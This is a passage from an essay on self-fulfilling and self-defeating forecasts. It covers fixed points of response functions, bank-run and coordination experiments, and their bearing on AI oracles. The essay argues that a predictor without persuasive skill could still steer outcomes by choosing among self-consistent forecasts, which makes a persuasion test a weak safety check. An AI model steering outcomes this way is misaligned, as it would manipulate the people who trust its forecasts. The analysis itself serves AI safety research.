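# Steering outcomes by choosing among self-consistent forecasts, without persuasive skill

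## When several forecasts would each come true

A public forecast can change the event it forecasts, because the people whose behaviour decides the event may read it and act on it. In a standard example, an agricultural economist foresees a glut of wheat and announces that the price will drop sharply. So many growers believe the announcement and put their land to other uses that the glut never arrives, and the price perhaps even rises a little. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) takes this example of a self-defeating prediction from the philosopher Roger Buck. Other forecasts make themselves more likely to come true. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and therefore displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) contrasts this example with traffic forecasts,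 which defeat themselves by sending drivers onto the road predicted to be quiet.

Sometimes each of several conflicting forecasts would come true if it were published. Suppose a newspaper that everyone trusts could print either "the bank will fail" or "the bank will survive" and be right. The editor can then help settle the bank's fate by choosing the headline, without saying anything false or making an argument. This matters for artificial intelligence because some researchers have proposed building oracles, systems that only predict, in the hope that a machine that answers questions and pursues no goals of its own would be safer than one that acts. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises the worry that an oracle's answers can manipulate the world too.

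### The response function

Let the forecast p be a number between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote or the probability that a bank will fail. The response function R gives the outcome, y = R(p), that would follow if p were published. If nobody reads the forecast, R is a flat line because the outcome is the same for every p. A forecast is self-consistent if R(p) = p, meaning that it is correct once people have read it and acted on it. Such a forecast is also called a fixed point, a self-fulfilling prophecy or a performatively stable point.

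In *The predictability of social events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) argued that, under mild conditions, there is a public forecast of prices that remains correct after people react to it. They were answering the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with authority and reach would set off activity that upset it. Correcting the forecast for that reaction would provoke a new one, endlessly. Herbert Simon reached the same result as Grunberg and Modigliani that year for elections, where a published poll may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

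Simon's version can be shown on a square graph, with the forecast p running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the outcome R(p) from 0 to 1 up the side. Forecast and outcome are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The graph of R starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If R is continuous, its graph has no breaks, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and wherever it does, R(p) = p. In symbols, R(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so by continuity it must equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1.

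The theorem assumes that continuity, meaning that a slightly different forecast must produce only a slightly different outcome. Harel gives reasons to doubt this. In a town with ten voters and two candidates, a vote share can take only eleven values, and 62.4 per cent is not among them. Shoppers who would pay 39.99 dollars may refuse to pay 40, so demand changes abruptly. The first problem nearly disappears in a large electorate, but the second does not, and where R jumps across the diagonal there may be no single correct forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, solves part of the problem by showing that a forecaster who may randomise can learn, from a manageable number of observed reactions, forecasts that match outcomes on average even where R is discontinuous. Perdomo also points out that the 1954 proofs establish that a self-consistent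 forecast exists but give no efficient method of finding one.

They give no count either. Nothing in the pencil argument limits the line to a single meeting with the diagonal.

### One crossing or three

The number of crossings depends a good deal on whether people want to do what others do. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding traffic jams are hermits. Where hermits dominate, a higher forecast lowers the outcome, so R slopes downward and, if it is continuous, crosses the rising diagonal exactly once. The wheat economist was in that position, so exactly one forecast, milder than the original, would have been right. Trackers make R slope upward, so it can meet the diagonal several times.

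Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with three crossings. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank, readers use the figure to decide whether to take their money out, and the probability of a run becomes

R(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product on the right is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so those are the self-consistent forecasts. The values of R at a few other points show the shape of the curve.

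| Published forecast | Probability of a run that follows | Position of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | above the diagonal |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | on it |
| 0.3 | 0.246 | below |
| 0.5 | 0.476 | below |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | on it |
| 0.7 | 0.718 | above |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | on it |
| 1 | 0.946 | below |

The newspaper can print a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of a run, and whichever it prints will be the correct probability. If it printed the same figure for many such banks, its record would look equally good whichever figure it chose, but if it chose 90 per cent, nine banks in ten would suffer a run.

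The crossings differ in what happens when the forecaster gets the number slightly wrong. If the paper starts by printing 0.5 and then each day prints the probability that its last forecast produced, the forecasts go from 0.5 to 0.476, 0.446 and 0.410, and continue falling towards 0.1. If it starts at 0.7, they go to 0.718 and 0.738, and continue rising towards 0.9. The crossings at 0.1 and 0.9 are stable because the curve there is flatter than the diagonal, with slopes of 0.4 and 0.64, so each correction removes part of the error. The crossing at 0.6 is unstable because the slope there is 1.225, so each correction makes the error more than a fifth larger. A forecaster who knew R exactly could still print 0.6 and be right, but one who relies on repeated correction will end up near 0.1 or 0.9, depending on the starting forecast.

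Buck took the 1954 theorem to be about such sequences, as if a correct public forecast were possible only where the corrections converge. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that this was a tempting mistake. Their theorem concerns whether the curve meets the diagonal, which it does at unstable crossings as well as stable ones.

If a change in the forecast always moves the outcome by less than some fixed fraction of that change, there can be only one self-consistent forecast, as Oesterheld and colleagues note. This is because the outcome rises by exactly as much as the forecast between any two self-consistent forecasts, so the average slope of R between them is 1. A forecaster therefore has a choice only if readers react strongly enough that, over at least part of the scale, the outcome rises by at least as much as the forecast.

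### Coordination games and Merton's bank

Reactions that strong are to be expected in coordination games, where each person's best action depends on what the others do, so more than one collective outcome can sustain itself. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1948), gives the classic illustration, a fictional bank that is flourishing in 1932 with a large part of its resources in liquid form. A rumour that the bank is insolvent leads depositors to queue for their savings, the queues alarm more depositors, and in two days the bank really is insolvent. Merton contrasted this with astronomers' predictions about Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit.

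Each of those depositors may have acted sensibly. Suppose that a depositor who withdraws today gets 100 dollars, and one who waits gets 110 if the bank survives and 40 if a run breaks it. Waiting pays better on average only if the probability of a run is below one in seven. A depositor who thinks a run is 10 per cent likely should therefore stay, and one who thinks it is 20 per cent likely should leave. Either choice turns out to be right if everybody makes it, because the bank survives if they all stay and fails if they all leave. Game theorists call each of these outcomes an equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing course alone.

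When people fully believe the forecaster, the forecasts that come true describe equilibria. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) analyzes small networks of people who each decide whether to cooperate. In one network, either of two forecasts would come true, but only one gives the group its best result. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to choose that one. *Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory* (2018) proves that an assistant can select an equilibrium for users by announcing only an aggregate of what they will do, without telling each person what to do.

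Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that evokes the behaviour which makes it true. "False" fits a rumour that a solvent bank is insolvent. It fits a forecast of what depositors will do less well, because that question may have no settled answer until they read the forecast. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, prefers "false or arbitrary", where "arbitrary" means that a different belief would have created a different reality. Biggs reserves "self-fulfilling prophecy" for cases in which people also mistake the cause, like depositors who conclude that the bank was unsound all along. This excludes conventions such as driving on the left in Britain, where drivers know that they keep left only because everyone else does. Readers of a forecast can likewise understand exactly how it influences them and still have good reason to follow it. *Conditioning Predictive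 Models* (2023) similarly argues that people may knowingly bring about a bad outcome if acting on the forecast is rational for each of them.

Some economists doubt that real situations offer as many outcomes as the models do. *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling* traces the multiplicity largely to two assumptions: that the underlying economic facts are common knowledge, and that in equilibrium people know what the others are doing. If people act on noisy signals instead, self-fulfilling beliefs can lead to a single outcome, and the paper applies this to bank runs. A front-page forecast may make several outcomes possible again, since every depositor can read it and assume that the others have too. How many crossings a real response function has is an empirical question, and some of the evidence comes from bank runs that economists have staged in the laboratory.

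### Influence, steering and persuasion

Selection means publishing one of several self-consistent forecasts, deliberately or not, and so helping to bring about the outcome it names. A forecaster influences an outcome if the forecast changes it, and steers if the forecast was chosen for the sake of that outcome. An editor who prints 90 per cent after tossing a coin has influenced the bank's fate, and one who prints it because of a bet against the bank has also steered it, though the depositors fare the same either way. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, locates the problem in agency rather than in influence as such. People consult an oracle in order to be influenced, but when many answers would be self-consistent, consistency alone does not determine which one they get. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes how the choice could go wrong without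 malice, since a model trained for accuracy might favour forecasts that lead to stable, easily predicted worlds, which are not generally good ones.

By contrast, persuasion, as researchers study it in language models (AI systems that produce text), is an intentional effort to influence someone through communication that appeals to their thinking. Persuasive skill is the ability to change someone's beliefs or actions through the content and wording of a message. Researchers test for it by checking, for instance, whether people's opinions shift after they read a model's writing.

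Such tests suggest the persuasion proxy, a way of judging whether it is safe to experiment with an AI predictor. A predictor that only publishes forecasts can affect the world only through the people who read them. The argument is that if it cannot persuade those readers, its forecasts cannot influence them, so experiments with it are safe. This argument has considerable merit. A forecast that nobody believes changes nothing, and Palacio-Vera finds that where everyone is a tracker, the obstacle to a correct public forecast is the forecaster's credibility. Researchers can also measure persuasive skill before anyone relies on the system, whereas they will seldom know the response function of a whole market or electorate in advance.

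A forecaster who cannot persuade people may still be able to change what they do. Merton's depositors reacted to a rumour and a queue, with no skilled speaker involved. In the 100-dollar example, a depositor changes course when their credence in a run rises from 10 to 20 per cent. A number from a source with a good record might be enough to cause that rise without any argument about the bank, though depositors could also ignore the number or doubt that others will heed it. What a forecaster needs in order to change the outcome may well differ between a bank run, an election and a credit rating, so each case has to be examined separately.

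## Random withdrawal forecasts in experimental bank runs

Real bank runs are poor evidence of what a forecast can do by itself. Arifovic and Jiang (2014), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, mention IndyMac, an American bank whose depositors panicked in 2008 after Senator Charles Schumer released a letter questioning its viability. Some people blamed the letter, but a senator's doubts are also news about the bank, and nobody knows what each depositor expected the others to do. In a laboratory, economists can hold the bank's condition constant, explain it to everyone, and vary only the forecast. Arifovic and Jiang did this with randomly generated forecasts. Such forecasts are a kind of sunspot, economists' term for a public signal that carries no information about the economy but can coordinate what people do.

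### The game

The experiment uses a simplified version of the model in Diamond and Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). A bank puts its depositors' money into investments that pay well only if held to maturity, but it promises to repay anyone who withdraws early, with some interest. This promise is valuable to people who do not know when they will need cash. But the bank could not repay everyone early even if it sold all its investments, so a depositor who expects a run has good reason to join it. Diamond and Dybvig observed that almost anything everyone can see could create that expectation, including "a negative government forecast, or even sunspots".

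In the laboratory version, N depositors each have 1 unit in the bank. Without talking to one another, they choose whether to withdraw or to wait. The bank pays r to each person who withdraws, multiplies what remains by R, and divides the proceeds equally among those who waited. If it has too little to pay r to everyone who asks, it divides all its money among them and those who waited get nothing. When e people withdraw, therefore,

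withdrawing pays min(r, N/e), and

waiting pays max(0, R(N − er)/(N − e)).

In the most informative version, N = 10, r = 1.54 and R = 2. If two people withdraw, the bank pays out 3.08 and has 6.92 left. This doubles to 13.84, so the eight who waited get 1.73 each.

| People withdrawing | Each withdrawer gets | Each person who waited gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
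| 5 | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 1.43 | 0 |
| 9 | 1.11 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.00 | – |

Withdrawing and waiting pay the same when there are three withdrawals. If everyone waits, each depositor gets 2, and one who withdrew instead would get only 1.54. If everyone withdraws, each gets 1, and one who waited instead would get nothing. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each depositor withdraws with a probability of about 30 per cent, but it is as unstable as the newspaper's middle forecast of 60 per cent.

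The forecaster has a choice only because the experimenters set no limit on how many withdrawals the bank would pay. Diamond and Dybvig showed that a bank can eliminate the run by refusing to pay after a certain number of withdrawals. If the bank in the table paid only the first two people who asked to withdraw, everyone else would be sure of 1.73, more than a withdrawal pays, so no forecast would give a depositor a reason to run.

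### The credence a forecast must produce

Suppose a depositor thinks that the other nine will all do the same thing, and let q be the depositor's credence that they will all withdraw. The expected payoffs are

1.54(1 − q) + 1q = 1.54 − 0.54q from withdrawing, and

2(1 − q) + 0q = 2 − 2q from waiting.

Withdrawing is better when 1.46q is greater than 0.46, so when q, the depositor's credence that the others will withdraw, is above about 31.5 per cent. Waiting is better only when the depositor's credence that the others will wait is above about 68.5 per cent. A depositor therefore needs less trust in a forecast to act on it if it predicts a run than if it predicts calm, because waiting during a run loses the 1 that withdrawing would have paid, while withdrawing from a calm bank gives up only 0.46.

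How much a forecast must change a depositor's belief also depends on what the depositor believed beforehand. A depositor who puts the chance of a run at 20 per cent would wait even without trusting a forecast of calm, and a forecast of a run would have to raise that estimate by 11.5 percentage points to prompt a withdrawal. A depositor who puts the chance at 50 per cent would withdraw without a forecast. A forecast of calm would change that decision only if the depositor thought such forecasts came true more than about two-thirds of the time.

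Assuming that the other depositors all act alike favors forecasts of calm. But a depositor may fear that a few will withdraw, and withdrawing is the better choice if at least four of the other nine do. A depositor who considered every number of withdrawals from zero to nine equally likely would expect 1.40 from withdrawing and 0.97 from waiting.

### Groups of ten

Arifovic and Jiang ran the game at Chapman University with 18 groups of ten people, each playing 50 paid rounds. Before every round, all ten screens showed one of two sentences. In the version with r = 1.54, the forecast was either that three or more people would withdraw (a run forecast) or that three or fewer would (a calm forecast). A random process picked the sentence and repeated the previous one with 80 per cent probability. Participants read in their instructions that the forecasts were random, that they could be wrong,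 and that "the experimenter does not know better than you" how many people would withdraw.

Participants knew that the forecasts were random, but they had just seen six of them come true. Each group first played six unpaid practice rounds, with three calm forecasts followed by three run forecasts, and the experimenters fixed the displayed number of withdrawals in each round to match the forecast. The written instructions did not reveal this. Earlier experiments had suggested that people follow a sunspot only after some such training.

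Arifovic and Jiang compared three values of r, with six groups for each. In theory both outcomes can sustain themselves at all three.

| Early payment r | Withdrawals at which both actions pay the same | Average withdrawals after a calm forecast | Average withdrawals after a run forecast | Groups that followed the forecasts throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 8 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0 of 6 |
| 1.54 | 3 | 3.30 | 8.39 | 4 of 6 |
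| 1.82 | 1 | 8.09 | 8.78 | 0 of 6 |

At r = 1.11 almost everyone waited whatever forecast the screen showed, and at r = 1.82 almost everyone withdrew. In both cases the response function was nearly flat, so in practice only one of the two forecasts could come true, even though each described an equilibrium. The forecaster had a choice of outcome only at r = 1.54.

The credence thresholds do not fully explain this pattern. At r = 1.11, a depositor who expects the others to act alike should withdraw once the credence in a run passes about 48 per cent, which does not seem hard to reach. But waiting pays at least as well as withdrawing unless all nine of the others withdraw. At r = 1.82, one other withdrawal is enough to remove the advantage of waiting. In both cases, most people can see what to do and can guess that the others see it too. At r = 1.54, the choice between the safer action and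 the one with the higher possible payoff is less clear, so people are unsure what the others will do. *Strategic uncertainty and the power of extrinsic signals* (Arifovic and Jiang, 2019), the published version of the study, attributes the strong response to this uncertainty.

The forecast was worded the same way in all 18 groups, except for the number, and it contained no argument. Depending on what the bank paid, its effect ranged from none to almost fully determining whether the bank failed. Testing how persuasive the sentence was could not have predicted that difference.

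In the four groups that followed the forecasts throughout, 79 to 96 per cent of choices matched the forecast when it predicted calm, and 78 to 85 per cent matched when it predicted a run. The group that followed the forecasts most closely averaged 0.36 withdrawals after calm forecasts and 8.46 after run forecasts. Because depositors kept making the forecasts true, the forecasts had a good record of accuracy even though they were random.

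The other two groups at r = 1.54 followed the forecasts for about 20 and 26 rounds and then drifted into a permanent run. In two early spells, calm forecasts had failed because too few members went back to waiting. Overall, the groups' choices matched the run forecasts 85 and 88 per cent of the time but the calm forecasts only 29 and 40 per cent of the time. This fits the credence thresholds, since a calm forecast needs more than twice as much trust as a run forecast. Arifovic and Jiang concluded that people keep believing such a signal only if outcomes keep matching it closely.

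In an earlier experiment without forecasts, reported in *Experimental Evidence of Bank Runs as Pure Coordination Failures*, Arifovic, Jiang and Xu (2011) had eight groups of ten play the same game for ten rounds at nearly the same setting. Six groups ended in a run or close to one, one settled on waiting, and one stayed in between, with six to eight people waiting. The comparison is rough because those groups played fewer rounds and had already played easier or harder versions of the game, but it suggests that many groups at this setting would have ended in a run without a published forecast.

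Following the forecasts was therefore reasonable. The 50 paid rounds contained 22 calm forecasts and 28 run forecasts, so a group that obeyed perfectly would have earned 22 × 2 + 28 × 1 = 72 units per person. A permanent run would have earned 50 and permanent waiting 100. The run forecasts considerably reduced the obedient groups' earnings, but the calm forecasts may have kept those earnings from falling further. The forecasts influenced these groups but, because they were random, did not steer them toward a particular outcome. Someone choosing the forecasts deliberately could probably have kept the four obedient groups waiting for most of the session by publishing a calm forecast every time, and could instead have reduced their earnings by publishing run forecasts.

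### Groups of more than 80

In *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020) linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia so that 1,246 participants could play the game in groups of either ten or 78 to 90. Participants read the same disclaimer that the experimenter knew no better than they did. Existing theory gave no reason to expect group size to matter. The credence threshold is 31.5 per cent for both 10 and 100 depositors, and the prediction from each of the seven standard criteria that Arifovic and colleagues used to work out which equilibrium a group would reach was also the same for both sizes.

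They used r = 1.54 again, and added a safer version with r = 1.33, in which the two actions pay the same when half the group withdraws. At r = 1.54 they tried two kinds of random sequence. In the persistent sequence, each forecast repeated the previous one with 80 per cent probability, as in the California experiment. In the independent sequence, each forecast was a fresh coin toss. They counted a group as having reached an outcome if at least 80 per cent of its members took the corresponding action in the last ten rounds.

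| Early payment r | Sequence of forecasts | Six groups of ten | Four groups of 78 to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54 | persistent | 4 waited, 2 ran | 4 ran |
| 1.54 | independent | 3 ran, 2 followed the forecasts, 1 waited | 4 ran |
| 1.33 | persistent | 6 waited | 4 waited |

No large group ended up following the forecasts. Seven of the eight large groups at r = 1.54 settled into a run almost at once. The random forecasts coordinated the eighth, which had 84 members, for a while. It mostly followed the first three announcements, but fell into a permanent run after the forecast returned to calm in period 39 and too few people went back to waiting.

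The small groups also followed the forecasts less than the groups in California did. Only two of the twelve small groups at r = 1.54 were following them at the end, and both had the independent sequence. None of the six groups with the persistent sequence were, compared with four of six in the earlier study, which used the same payoffs, group size and persistence. Arifovic and colleagues told participants that they would spend the practice rounds playing against robots whose decisions the experimenters had generated beforehand. This difference in procedure may account for some of the gap, because a forecast that comes true among robots is weak evidence that people will act on it.

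The timing of the forecast changes may also have mattered. The independent sequence switched from a run forecast to a calm one between the first and second paid rounds, while people still knew little about one another. The persistent sequence did not change until the ninth paid round. Arifovic and colleagues suggest that by then most people had a good idea of what the others would do and had less need for a forecast.

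In the first paid round, nobody had yet seen how the others in their group behaved. This round is the closest the experiment comes to a real bank run, since depositors do not get to repeat a real run fifty times. With identical payoffs, 64 per cent of people withdrew in the large groups that began with a run forecast, compared with 31 per cent in the large groups that began with a calm forecast. Waiting stops being the better choice when 30 per cent withdraw, so on average the run forecast came true easily and the calm forecast missed by about one percentage point. Arifovic and colleagues caution that some people who acted as the forecast indicated may have intended to do so anyway. The two sets of groups had also read different descriptions of how often the forecast would change. Even so, the forecast is the most likely reason for the 33-point gap.

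That influence faded quickly. When the independent sequence first switched, from run to calm, 39 per cent of people in the large groups switched from withdrawing to waiting in the same round, about the same share as in the small groups. At the next switch, only 16 per cent of people in the large groups followed the forecast, compared with 25 per cent in the small groups of ten. Over the whole experiment the averages were 6 and 33 per cent, although with so few groups this difference is only marginally significant. From the second paid round onward, more than 85 per cent of people in the large groups at r = 1.54 withdrew in consecutive rounds, compared with 41 per cent in the small groups. People in the large groups had started to base their decisions on what their group had done earlier instead of on the forecast.

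Arifovic and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of size but do not choose between them, since they did not design the experiment to tell them apart. One is that people find a large group harder to predict and so withdraw to be safe. In a questionnaire afterwards, 16 to 22 per cent of those in large groups at r = 1.54 described a strategy of withdrawing at first and perhaps waiting later, while hardly anyone in the small groups did. The other is that one person has more influence in a small group. In a group of ten that is close to the threshold of three withdrawals, one person who switches to waiting can make waiting the better choice for everybody, and the others can see the change on their screens. In a group of 84, one person's switch can neither make waiting the better choice nor produce a change the others can see. Accepting a loss for a few rounds to lead the others back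 to waiting, or back to following the forecasts, is therefore worth considering in a small group but nearly pointless in a large one.

A simulation gives some support to the second explanation. Arifovic and colleagues programmed artificial depositors to learn from past payoffs, taking into account how their own choice would have changed the total. At r = 1.54, groups of 10 ended in a run 64 per cent of the time and groups of 100 did so 96 per cent of the time. The simulation shows that one person's effect on the total could produce a difference of this kind, but not that the human participants reasoned this way.

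### A forecaster with a good record

A forecaster could therefore decide the outcome in small groups that were unsure what to do, even without persuasive skill. The failure in large groups is harder to interpret, because participants knew that the forecasts contained no information, whereas people consult a real forecaster because it is usually right. Arifovic and colleagues similarly suggest that official announcements may coordinate people better because they normally reflect the state of the economy. Neither experiment tested a forecaster with a good record in a large group.

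The payoffs suggest that a forecast of a run comes true in a large group inclined to wait once about 30 per cent of its members act on it, while a forecast of calm in a group inclined to withdraw needs about 70 per cent. The 39 per cent who moved with the first change of forecast would therefore have been enough to start a run in the first group but far too few to prevent one in the second. A forecaster known to be right nine times in ten might well get 70 per cent to act, provided that depositors also expected one another to trust it. Earning that trust could be called a form of persuasion, though it requires no skill with words.

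Group size could then work in the forecaster's favour. Suppose that after a calm forecast each depositor independently waits with a probability of 65 per cent. In a group of ten, the forecast comes true if no more than three withdraw, and the chance of that is about 51 per cent. In a group of 84, the limit is 25 withdrawals, and the chance falls to about 19 per cent. If the probability of waiting rises to 75 per cent, the chances become about 78 per cent for the group of ten and 87 per cent for the group of 84. Luck matters less in a large group, so on this simple calculation a larger bank helps a forecaster whom slightly more than enough depositors follow and hurts one whom slightly too few follow.

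## Market prices, elections and AI agents: other coordination experiments

The bank-run experiments do not establish how much of the forecasts' effect came from the practice rounds, the wording or the game itself. Other economists have given equally uninformative signals to people trading in markets or playing simpler games. They varied what the signals meant, who could see them and what else people could see, so their results help show when a signal can determine which outcome people reach.

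### Announcements about a market price

Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, built a market with two equilibrium prices. Five buyers and five sellers, with two units each to buy or sell, traded over ten periods of four minutes. Every buyer had a high and a low set of values, and every seller had a high and a low set of costs. If the price reached 150, the high values and costs applied to everyone, and otherwise the low ones did. Buyers who expected a high price could therefore afford to bid high, and sellers who expected one asked for more, which produced the high price they expected. Expectations of a low price were self-fulfilling in the same way.

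In the bank-run game everyone prefers calm to a run, but these traders did not all prefer the same price. Two buyers and two sellers earned more at the high price, another two of each earned more at the low price, and the remaining buyer and seller earned the same at both.

Before each period the experimenters tossed a coin in front of everyone and announced either "the forecast is high" or "the forecast is low". The traders knew that the toss determined the announcement. In one version of the market, a closed-book call market, they submitted bids and offers simultaneously, without seeing anyone else's, and the experimenters then calculated a single price, which followed the announcement every time. In the other version, a double auction, traders saw bids, offers and sales as they happened, and the announcements mattered in only four of nine cases, according to Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer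 (2012), in *The Power of Sunspots*.

Duffy and Fisher attribute the difference to the flow of information. A trader in a double auction can watch where the price is heading and try to push it towards whichever level pays them more. In a call market, traders have only the announcement to go on. Members of the large bank-run groups had to play a few rounds before their own group's behaviour could guide them, whereas traders in a double auction get that information within minutes.

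The announcement stopped working in the call market when Duffy and Fisher changed it to "the forecast is sunshine" or "the forecast is rain". Fehr and colleagues point out that traders who heard "high" and "low" had first been trained to link each announcement to a price, while traders who heard about the weather had not, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the words from that of the training. Either way, the traders in the weather sessions had no shared idea of which price "rain" stood for. They needed a common code, which is a much smaller requirement than a convincing message.

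When people have been trained on a signal, their later behavior does not always show that the signal works. In an older experiment by Marimon, Spear and Sunder, squares on the screen blinked red and yellow in alternate periods while the number of traders also alternated. The experimenters then held the number of traders constant and left the squares blinking. In four of five sessions people kept alternating their price forecasts, but Fehr and colleagues note that this may have been habit rather than a response to the squares.

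### Public and private signals

The later version of *The Power of Sunspots* (Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer, 2017) reports an experiment that used no training. Two players each pick a number from 0 to 100 without communicating, and both lose money in proportion to the square of the difference between their numbers. Any pair of matching numbers is an equilibrium, and all such pairs pay the same. Because the penalty is squared, a player's best choice is the average of what they expect their partner to pick. Someone with no idea what to expect does best by picking 50, and without a signal people soon settled there.

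In another version, a random draw put either 0 or 100 on both screens. Suppose the number is 100, and a player thinks that the partner will copy it with probability w and will otherwise pick 50. The player's best choice is

100w + 50(1 − w) = 50 + 50w,

which is 60 if w is 20 per cent and 75 if w is 50 per cent. A depositor in the bank-run game changes course only when credence in a run passes a threshold, but here even a slight belief that the partner will heed the signal justifies moving some way towards it.

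Pairs who saw only public signals reliably ended up following them, even though nobody had told them to and copying a 0 or a 100 risked larger losses than picking 50 if the partner chose differently. They also handled two public signals without confusion, picking the average, 50, when the numbers differed.

In theory, private signals should not affect players' choices in this game. Suppose each player privately sees either 0 or 100, and the two numbers match 90 per cent of the time. A player who sees 100 and expects the partner to copy the partner's own number should pick 90, because there is a one in ten chance that the partner saw 0. But the partner can reason the same way, picking 90 after seeing 100 and 10 after seeing 0. The best reply to that is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 82, and the best reply to someone who reasons that far is 75.6. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance from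 50, so the reasoning settles only at 50, where both players ignore their signals. Fehr and colleagues prove that, in general, no equilibrium choice in this game depends on a private signal.

Some groups followed their private signals anyway when the signals were highly correlated. People evidently do not carry the reasoning through to the end. It may therefore be enough for most people to have seen much the same forecast, even if it is not public in the theorists' strict sense, where everyone has seen it, everyone knows that everyone has, and so on.

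Private signals harmed coordination more when players also saw a public one. Some players then gave weight to their private number, and their groups either failed to coordinate fully or settled on choices closer to 50 than the public signal indicated. Others ended up ignoring every signal. In the 2012 version, Fehr and colleagues found that earnings were lower when choices moved part of the way towards the signals than when people either ignored the signals or followed them completely.

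Central banks face a version of this problem. A bank that publishes an inflation forecast, without promising any action, may hope that businesses will expect that rate and set their prices accordingly. Fehr and colleagues suggest that private forecasts of similar prominence could weaken such announcements. But their game favors public signals in one respect, because all the equilibria pay the same and players lose nothing by using a random number to choose among them.

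### Forecasts that spoil coordination

People have more reason to resist a forecast when it points to an outcome that is worse for all of them. Siebert and Yang (2020), in *Coordination Problems Triggered by Sunspots in the Laboratory*, tested this with a stag hunt, a game in which players can cooperate for a large reward or each settle for a smaller, safer one. Groups of three played for 40 periods. A player who chose option A received 12 euros if both others also chose A, and nothing otherwise. Option B always paid 7 euros.

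Choosing A is better on average if the chance that both others choose it is above 7/12, or about 58 per cent. If they decide independently and are equally likely to choose A, each must be at least 76 per cent likely to do so. If one member is unlikely to choose A, the other two do better on average by not choosing it.

Before each period, participants watched a video of a die roll, which they knew would decide whether they read "the majority will choose strategy A" or "the majority will choose strategy B". In one treatment, three of the six faces produced the B forecast, and in another, five did. Siebert and Yang also ran groups without any forecast, which Arifovic and Jiang had not done in their study of random withdrawal forecasts. In the table, a group has settled if all its members kept to the same pattern throughout the last ten periods.

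| | No forecast | B forecast on 3 faces | B forecast on 5 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of three | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| People choosing A in the first period | 76% | 37% | 53% |
| Groups unanimous in the first period | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Groups that settled on A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Groups that settled on B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Groups that settled on following the forecast | – | 0 | 4 |
| Groups that did not settle | 1 | 2 | 1 |

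The die gave a B forecast in the first period of both treatments. Without a forecast, people chose A at almost exactly the rate at which A and B pay the same on average. With the B forecast, the share choosing A fell to 45 per cent across the two treatments, a rate at which A would have paid only about 2.50 euros on average. The fall is statistically clear in the treatment where three faces of the die produced the B forecast, and weaker in the one where five did.

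None of the twelve groups in the five-face treatment was unanimous in the first period. Since 19 of their 36 members chose A, two people must have chosen A in seven groups and one person in the other five. The forecast of a majority for B was false in those seven groups, but in each of them the one person who chose B left the other two with nothing. Some of those people would have chosen B without a forecast, as about a quarter of the comparison groups did, but complete failure to agree was significantly more common here than in those groups. A forecast can evidently do harm without coming true if it makes a few people cautious in a game where A succeeds only when everyone chooses it.

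Most groups recovered. Over the whole session, groups without a forecast reached the all-A outcome in 76 per cent of periods, compared with 64 and 54 per cent in the two forecast treatments, but with so few groups these differences could be due to chance. Four groups learned to follow the die's forecasts, all in the treatment where it usually predicted B. Following the forecasts in that treatment pays 7.83 euros a period on average, barely more than always playing safe, while half the groups in the treatment had settled on an outcome worth 12. Siebert and Yang attribute this to risk, because when most forecasts are for B, following them is only slightly riskier than always choosing B.

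The experimenters also ran one session in which the die predicted A five times in six. They saw no effect and did not continue with it. Most people choose A without encouragement, so a forecast of A could change few people's choices.

Random forecasts can pull people towards a worse outcome more in some games than in others. In *Are Sunspots Learnable?*, Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna found that people in a small experimental economy coordinated on random announcements even though one of the two steady states paid less. But in an experiment by Beugnot and colleagues, which Siebert and Yang discuss, groups of three chose between "work" and "strike" in a game where work paid better and was safer. Random announcements caused about a quarter of participants to miss the better outcome, but no group adopted the announcements as a guide.

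### Elections with a divided majority

An election can have several self-consistent forecasts, none of them mistaken, because voters want different things. In *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, Myerson and Weber (1993) describe a voting equilibrium, in which people vote according to their preferences and their beliefs about which candidates have a chance, and the count confirms those beliefs. They prove that at least one such equilibrium always exists.

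Suppose 100 people vote, each for one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Thirty like Ash best and Birch almost as much, thirty like Birch best and Ash almost as much, and forty want Cedar. Sixty voters prefer both Ash and Birch to Cedar, but if they all vote for their favourites, Cedar wins. A forecast that Ash will win can come true, and so can a forecast that Birch will win or that Cedar will.

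| Published forecast (Ash, Birch, Cedar) | What the sixty do | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 0, 40 | Birch's supporters switch to Ash | Ash |
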